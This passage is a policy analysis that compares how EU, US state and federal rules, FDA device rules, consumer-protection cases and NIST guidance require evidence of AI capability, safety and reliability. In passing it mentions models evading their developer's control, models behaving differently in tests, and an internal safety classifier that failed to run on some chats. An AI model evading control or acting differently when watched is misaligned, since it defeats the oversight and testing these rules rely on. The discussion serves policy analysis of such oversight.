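*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. Some of the requests covered independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests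 suggest that the AI Office is using its powers, though sending a questionnaire is much easier than examining a model.

The AI Office may not have enough people to examine many models in depth. Before enforcement began, Ana Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The European Commission has invited experts to a workshop on what qualifications and independence it should require of evaluators hired by developers.

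### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit or law enforcement, come much closer to requiring evidence of field reliability. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must tell buyers, in the instructions for use, how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

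The law sets no minimum figure, because an error rate that is acceptable for a system that sorts job applications might be unacceptable for one that controls a power station. However, providers can choose different measures and test conditions, so their declared figures may not be comparable. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could reduce this problem.

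The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use after going on sale. The data can come from the organisations that use the system. A provider of hiring software could therefore find that the software is less accurate than declared when it assesses a new group of applicants. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance before sale, and national authorities can investigate afterwards. The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

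None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The law firm Cooley explains that the EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, though most of the duties no longer apply directly to machinery. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly.

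The amendments also weakened the rules on monitoring plans. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template but must publish guidance by 2 September 2027. Companies will still need a plan, and the duties for stand-alone systems start only three months after that deadline. If each company counts failures in its own way, regulators will have trouble comparing the counts.

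### California, New York and Congress

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. It has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use outside evaluators or reach a particular score.

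California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including help with a weapon of mass destruction and a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

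SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can therefore challenge a published safety claim, but a sincere claim based on weak tests could be wrong but legal. Unlike the Commission, the state has no automatic right to test the model.

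New York followed with the RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is broadly similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A federal law could override both. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* describes a White House proposal for such a law, which would create no new regulator, but the proposal had not become law by July. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would instead make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, but Congress has not passed it.

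### The White House accord

The federal government has instead obtained voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight, which Infosecurity Magazine describes:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent unintended access to other systems
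- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems found
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and ensures that the company acts on them

The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding. As the National Law Review points out, it contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same January date.

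Under the accord, a company may have to hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will check. The accord does not specify what the auditor must test, who qualifies, what counts as independence or what a board committee must do about a serious finding. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the results. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common auditor or testing method either, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

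The auditor's main question is also narrow. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, auditors assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An auditor with access to the right records could catch a failure like the one at Anthropic, where classifiers did not run on contractors' chats. But controls can operate as intended and still be too weak. For example, a company that intends to review 1% of its agents' sessions could pass the audit even if 1% is far too few.

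Seven AI companies made a similar promise at the White House in 2023, in voluntary commitments that included testing by independent experts. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology. The 2026 accord adds boards and deadlines, which make it easier to see whether a company has done anything.

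In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The developers don't pay these testers, but the testing is based on an agreement rather than a general legal duty.

### Medical devices need evidence before and after sale

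The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device, such as a program that looks for strokes on brain scans. For the riskiest devices, manufacturers must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data. For most AI devices, the manufacturer only has to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which often doesn't require a trial with patients. This rule and the EU code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models share a weakness, because the quality of the new evidence depends partly on how well anyone tested the older product or model.

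Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused, and some malfunctions, normally within 30 days. The FDA can also order further studies of certain devices. For software updates, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve in advance a plan that specifies which changes it will make and how it will test them. Developers of general-purpose AI have no equivalent duty to get a regulator's agreement for each product update.

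*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 medical AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the manufacturers had reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected in the past, and 93 had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site. A program can do well on old scans from one hospital but worse with another hospital's patients and equipment. The summaries may leave out some of the evidence the FDA saw.

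Later data suggest that testing before sale misses some faults. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall is also a sign that the rules after sale are working, since somebody found the fault and the manufacturer had to act. The study can't show how many faults nobody found, and many of the devices had been on the market for only a short time.

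Injury reports are less useful for measuring reliability because, like the crash reports for automated cars, they don't show how often the product was used. They also depend on someone noticing that the software contributed to the harm, which is difficult when a doctor made the final decision. The medical rules are still much stronger than those for a general-purpose chatbot, but they don't guarantee that anyone has measured the failure rate.

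### When an advertised figure is false

Consumer-protection law covers products that no AI law regulates. In the United States, a seller must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against companies that lack one.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, which is little better than chance if half the texts come from AI. According to the FTC's complaint, Workado promoted the tool for a wide range of writing, but the underlying model had only been trained to classify academic text effectively. So even if the 98% figure had been right for student essays, it would have been a poor guide to the tool's accuracy on blog posts.

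The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The company can't make claims about the effectiveness of its detection products without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance, but it was not fined.

Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI software for summarising patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general's investigators concluded that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Under a settlement in September 2024, Pieces must explain what any advertised measure means and how it was calculated, and must warn customers about known harmful uses of its products. The company paid no fine, denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented the rate accurately.

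By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. If they recognised only half of such errors, they would have to check about 600,000. They would also need a clear definition of "severe", because a narrow one can make almost any rate look low.

These cases can punish or correct a false claim about capability, safety or reliability, but they don't force a company to measure anything it doesn't advertise. Precise figures are also easier to challenge than slogans. Replit's slogan, "safest place for vibe coding", included no failure rate that an investigator could compare with test results. This kind of law can therefore encourage sellers to be vague, unless customers insist on numbers.

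### What NIST says a benchmark can support

Voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have helped both companies. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends demonstrating a system's performance in conditions similar to those where people will use it, and documenting how far the results generalise beyond those conditions. Under this guidance, a company in Workado's position would test its detector on blog posts before promoting it to people who check blog posts.

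A more technical NIST report from 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes two claims that a benchmark score can support. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the test questions might have come from. A claim about generalized accuracy is more uncertain because another sample of questions could have been easier or harder.

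Repeated runs on a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond can measure a model's benchmark accuracy quite precisely, but they can't remove the uncertainty about how it would do on other questions. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, so it doesn't establish how well a chemist would do with the model's help.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Measured capability | Safety claim | Field reliability | Who provides evidence, and when | Who checks it |
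|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Yes, especially dangerous abilities | Yes, for systemic risks | Only where it bears on systemic risk | Developer, before release and afterwards | AI Office; outside evaluators, with exemptions |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Yes, declared accuracy | Yes | Yes | Provider, before sale and throughout use, from December 2027 or later | Mostly the provider before sale; national authorities or the AI Office afterwards |
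| California's SB 53 | Only as part of risk assessments | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Only critical safety incidents | Developer, at release and after incidents | Attorney general, if there may be a violation |
| White House accord | Monitoring, with no set tests | Controls for certain risks | Not separately | Signatories, with deadlines from 31 December 2026 | Auditors whom the companies choose; board committees |
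| US medical-device rules | Yes, for the medical use | Yes | Partly, through reports of harm and some further studies | Manufacturer, before and after sale | FDA |
| US consumer-protection law | If advertised | If advertised | If advertised | Seller, before making the claim | FTC and state attorneys general, usually after a complaint or investigation |
| NIST guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Organisations that choose to follow it | Nobody is required to |

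### Thresholds, monitoring or neither?

Supporters of capability thresholds argue that governments can't wait for accident statistics when one accident could be a catastrophe. A threshold requires developers to add protection once a model can cause serious harm, even if it has never caused any. Samwald and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific data are still incomplete. This argument is strong for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but much weaker for wrongful refunds, which a company can count and repay.

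The amount of computing power used in training is a convenient first threshold because a developer knows it before release, but it is only a proxy for capability. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be above the EU's threshold and below California's, although it would be equally dangerous in both places. A small model can also do considerable harm if a hospital relies on it for the wrong job. When Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter Californian bill in 2024, he objected that focusing on the largest models could create a false sense of security. He wanted the law to consider whether people used a system in risky settings or for critical decisions.

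If regulators monitor outcomes and learn quickly about the failures that occur, they don't need to predict every kind of failure. Monitoring also avoids the problem that models behave differently in tests. It works best for harms that are fairly common, easy to recognise and possible to repair. It can come too late for a catastrophe, and it can make a careful company that searches its logs look worse than one that doesn't.

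Opponents of compulsory testing worry about cost and delay. CGTN (2026) reported that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation. Small companies would find a long evaluation harder to afford than OpenAI would, and a delay could keep a useful product from the people it would help. These are real drawbacks, but the argument assumes that the regulation is unnecessary. For a model that might help people carry out cyberattacks, a test could help establish whether regulation is needed.

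A more specific objection is that compulsory tests become outdated. A law that named SWE-bench Verified, for example, would have been out of date within a few years. The National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may last longer than detailed technical rules. The EU code avoids much of this problem by requiring state-of-the-art evaluations without choosing one benchmark for every model. But developers and regulators can disagree about what the state of the art is.

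Governments could also ask for better outcome data without prescribing any test. Article 55 and SB 53 both require reports of serious incidents, but neither makes developers publish the number of sessions in which a model could have caused one. With that number, regulators could calculate a failure rate. They would still need to check the developer's logs, and the EU's new rules give the Commission broad powers to demand access.
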